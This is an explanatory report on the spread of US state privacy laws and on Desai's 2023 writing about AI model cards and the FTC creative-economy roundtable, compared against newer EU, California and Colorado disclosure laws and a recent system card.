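Few states followed Iowa's precedent. Seven more states passed comprehensive laws in 2024, none did in 2025, and Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026. National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026) counts 23 states in total, which matches the IAPP's method of counting. Byte Back (2026) counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The four newest laws will take effect between January 2027 and January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

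States have usually modeled their laws on Virginia's. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes all four of the 2026 laws as generally following Virginia's approach. Of the 21 laws that ITIF compared before Louisiana and Vermont enacted theirs, only Iowa's and Utah's lacked a right to correct data, and Utah has since added one. Desai was right that Iowa's law was unusually easy on business, but legislators elsewhere did not need to make such large concessions.

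They did keep enforcement gentle. Vermont's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have let individuals sue, then signed one in June 2026 that leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives companies 60 days to fix violations. Critics think the Virginia model is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had already helped grade the first 19 state laws, eight of which got an F and none an A. In *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026), EPIC wrote that those two states' new laws "fail to meaningfully protect consumers".

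The main exception is Maryland, whose 2024 law bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect only the data they reasonably need to provide a product or service the customer asked for. Desai and Castic had described almost the same limit in the federal bill as a duty of loyalty, so by their test at least one state has now gone somewhat beyond a duty of care.

Other states are tightening their laws in smaller steps. Fazlioglu counts eight that amended theirs in the first half of 2025, and *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) reports significant amendments in Virginia, Maryland and Connecticut in 2026. Massachusetts may go further. Its House voted 146–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would ban all sales of precise location data, but the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, according to *Massachusetts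 Lawmakers Unanimously Pass Comprehensive Privacy Protections* (PYMNTS, 2026).

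## What has she written about AI?

Desai's two IAPP pieces on AI are short and date from the second half of 2023. *5 things to know about AI model cards* contains most of her own argument on the subject, and the other piece is her notes on the Federal Trade Commission roundtable. Both include the complaint that developers call their training data "publicly available" when some of it should never have been public. Disclosure laws in Europe and California have since dealt with part of that complaint.

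### What goes into a model card

A team of Google researchers introduced model cards in 2018, when police forces, employers, hospitals and lenders were starting to rely on AI models, according to Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*. Desai lists six parts:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version, architecture and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer did not design the model for
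- performance metrics, with the conditions that affect them, such as lighting or the age of the people in a photograph
- training data, including where it came from and what it contains
- quantitative analysis, which she describes as covering the model's biases and limitations
- ethical considerations, with recommendations for further testing and monitoring

The conditions matter because a model can score well on average but badly in some of them. Suppose a face detector finds 99% of faces in good light but only 80% in poor light. If a tenth of the test pictures are dark, its overall score is about 97%, and a buyer who wants it for a car park at night can't tell from that score that it misses a fifth of faces in poor light. A good card gives the two scores separately.

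Her list leaves out one part of the 2018 proposal, a section on test data. The omission matters because a developer can raise a score by testing on easier pictures.

Desai expected different readers to use different parts of the card. A company deciding whether to buy a system could treat the card as a specification sheet, and its privacy staff could check whether the model would use personal data.

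### Transparency and explainability

Desai treats transparency and explainability as related but distinct principles. In her view, explainability gives people a basic understanding of what a system does and how, while transparency "lifts the lid" and lets them see inside it. She thinks model cards provide both.

This distinction is hard to apply because both halves of it are about how the system works. Desai comes closer to the usual distinction when she mentions the debate over what to tell individuals about how a model "arrived at an output". A bank's model card, for example, might state that the model learned from ten years of loan records and is less accurate for people under 25. That mostly provides transparency rather than explainability, which would normally mean telling a 23-year-old applicant why the bank turned her down.

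Colorado's new law on automated decisions has separate rules for developers and the companies that use their systems. Developers must give those companies documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations, Byte Back reports. A company that makes an adverse decision about someone's job, loan or housing has 30 days to explain it to that person. Under draft rules from August 2026, a vague reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.

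### The cards she compared

Desai described three model cards and one alternative. The card for Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, was plain text in the appendix of a research paper and included the carbon footprint of training. (She credits the card jointly to Meta and Microsoft, but Meta built the model and Microsoft was its launch partner.) OpenAI's card for GPT-3 was also plain text, with sections on data, performance and limitations and a link for sending comments.

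Google's card for its face detection model was easier for a layperson to follow. It illustrated each limitation with a picture, such as one of an out-of-focus woman whose face the model might miss, and let visitors test the model on their own photographs.

IBM's AI Factsheet holds much the same information, but Desai concluded that its main purpose was to manage models within a company rather than inform outsiders. Managers use it to see which of their company's models are in development, awaiting validation or in use, and to pass information between data scientists and administrators. Her conclusion fits the product she described, although IBM researchers had first proposed factsheets in 2018 as a way for suppliers to win customers' trust.

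### Her criticisms, and why she still supported the cards

Desai first criticizes model cards for serving developers better than the public. She compares them to privacy nutrition labels, which researchers introduced in 2009 to show consumers what a company does with their data. A model card should be as easy to read, but reducing a complex model to about a page takes effort, and most cards assume a reader who already knows the field. Desai calls this "both a feature and a bug", because developers need a way to tell the companies deploying their models what those models can't do.

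Brooks and her co-authors made the same criticism in December 2024 and tried to fix the problem by rewriting part of the card for Llama 3.1, a later Meta model. They replaced "publicly available sources" with "data downloaded from the internet", which is plainer and more candid. But they also added a claim that is not in the original passage, that no humans monitored the training data by hand. Simplifying a card can introduce errors, so someone who knows the model has to check the result.

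Desai's second criticism is the most important. Developers often summarise their training data as open-source or publicly available information, but she points out that this can include private data that became public through a breach or poor access controls. If a thief posts a clinic's patient list on an open website, a program that collects web pages for training may pick it up. The developer can then truthfully call the data publicly available, and the patients have no way of knowing their records were included.

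Brooks and colleagues describe a worse case. In 2023 a Stanford study found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a huge public collection of images and captions from the web. In the card for one popular model trained on LAION data, the developers gave only a general warning that the collection was "uncurated" and might lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". They left out the facts a buyer most needed, which were the Stanford finding and the result of a check of 3,000 image-caption pairs, in which LAION's filter had correctly tagged only four of twelve harmful items.

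Finally, Desai worried that a card could become a "crutch" that lets a company treat accountability as a formality. She did not raise the related problem that developers write their own cards and usually nobody checks them. The nutrition labels she compared them to had this problem too. Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in 2020, and reporters soon found apps whose labels were wrong.

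She supported model cards anyway, because they give developers a standard format that lets people compare models, encourage collaboration and make it easier to build on earlier work. The comparison argument was optimistic in 2023, since her own examples had different sections and reported different information. Even so, a buyer can learn more from an incomplete card than from none, and can ask the developer about the gaps.

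Camille François, J. Nathan Matias and their co-authors argue that model cards could also help AI companies catch up with other industries on child-safety transparency, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre on technology and society.

### What developers must now disclose

Desai wrote in 2023 that there were no mandatory requirements for model cards. That is no longer a safe summary, although most of the new laws require particular disclosures and leave the format open. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, present transparency as something developers now need in order to comply with rules such as the EU AI Act. Four laws cover much of what she wanted to see on a card:

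| Law | Applies from | Who gets the information | What it requires on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Regulators and business customers, plus a summary for the public | A public summary of sources |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | The public | Nothing |
| California's training data law | January 2026 | The public | A public summary, including whether the data contains personal information |
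| Colorado's automated decisions law | January 2027 | Companies that use the system | Documentation for those companies |

The EU rules cover models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give a version to companies that build products on the model, but neither document has to be public. They must also publish a summary of the training data, and the European Commission's template for it is fairly specific. A large developer must name the main public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

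California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it applies only to a handful of the largest developers. Husch Blackwell lawyers called it the country's second substantive state law on AI. With each new model, a developer must publish the intended uses, any restrictions on use, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may put all of this in a model card, so the law comes close to requiring one. But it does not require them to disclose anything about training data, the part of the card that worried Desai most.

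A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data includes personal information as the CCPA defines it. That definition excludes information that is lawfully public, such as a post its author left open to everyone. Stolen patient records are not lawfully public, so they should count, but only if the developer knows it has them. A developer that answers "yes" doesn't have to say whose information it is or how it became available. The law therefore only partly addresses her objection.

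Colorado's law has changed the most. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act shortly before it was due to take effect and replaced it with a much narrower one, Byte Back reports. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set an October hearing on rules to clarify what developers and their customers must do. The draft rules would also require a company that builds another firm's system into its own product to obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on. This would help buyers who might otherwise never receive a model card.

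### A system card compared with her list

Leading AI companies now often publish a system card, a longer document that covers a model's safety tests and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is more than a hundred pages long. Its coverage of testing goes well beyond Desai's list, with long sections on bias, dangerous capabilities and whether the model behaves deceptively. It has less on the details she put first, and doesn't give the model's size or describe its architecture.

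Anthropic describes its training data in a few paragraphs. It lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who consented, and data it generated itself. It says its web crawler does not enter pages that need a password or login.

This is better than the Llama cards, but it doesn't answer Desai's objection. The login rule keeps the crawler out of a clinic's patient portal, but the crawler can still collect a copy of the clinic's records that someone has posted on an open page. Readers also can't tell how much of the data came from each source or which sites Anthropic used. Companies have become much more open about what their models do than about the data used to train them.

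### The FTC roundtable

IAPP's *Notes from the FTC's Creative Economy and Generative AI Roundtable* (2023) describes an online event at which twelve people from the creative industries discussed what AI was doing to their work. Hollywood's writers had just ended a strike in which AI was a central issue. (The notes date the event to 6 October, but the FTC held it on 4 October.)

Some of the writers had found their work in training data, although they had never made it freely available. Developers had obtained it through web scrapers and sites that host pirated books. Desai had raised the same objection to "publicly available" data, but here copyright was at stake as well as privacy. Speakers also complained that people were using AI to imitate authors and selling the results on Amazon in competition with them. One argued that this fell within the FTC's power to police unfair and deceptive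 practices.

A screenwriter, a digital designer and a voice actor said that the client who commissions their work usually gets the copyright. A studio might therefore license an artist's drawings for AI training without asking her, so a rule that protected only copyright owners would not protect many of the people who spoke.

Performers were concerned about their own faces and voices. Film companies had made background actors undergo 3D body scans without saying how they would use the scans or whether they would pay for them. Desai also gives the example of a voice actor who records a Pepsi advertisement and later hears an AI version of their voice in an advertisement for Coke. If the first contract gave Pepsi exclusive rights, the actor could face a legal dispute over a recording they never made.

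The speakers wanted developers to ask creators for consent, credit and pay them, and disclose which creative works they train on. They also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement" when a model imitates artists without their consent. Such an order requires a company to delete a model built on data it had no right to use. Several speakers still saw benefits in AI, such as more natural voices for people who rely on speech synthesizers.

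Desai mostly reports these views without judging them. She may be giving her own view when she writes that "public policy and legislation is crucial" to protect creative workers whom the strikes did not help, but the statement follows remarks by two union negotiators and may only summarise them. In its own staff report on the event, published that December, the FTC (2023) noted that some of the issues were relevant to its enforcement powers.

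### Later work on AI

Desai returned to model cards in *AI Governance*, a Jus Cogens podcast episode in which Omer Akif interviewed her about how organisations use them to explain their models. The episode notes list her IAPP article as the source.

She has no known publications or talks on AI for Husch Blackwell, although her June 2026 byline includes AI in her practice area. Her only known post for the firm, published in May by Healthcare Law Insights (2026), has three co-authors and is about deadlines for making digital services accessible to disabled people. Four days later, the same blog published a post by her colleagues on AI in contracts.

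She also has no known article on a state AI bill. Her IAPP list covers state privacy laws, including Washington's health data act, which extends to inferences that algorithms draw. Timing probably explains much of the gap, since Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, after her fellowship. States were also passing narrower laws by then. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists an Alabama law, in force since October 2024, that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to realistic computer-generated images.

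She also has no known published work on catastrophic AI risk or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The "alignment problem" in the title of her white paper is about data sales.
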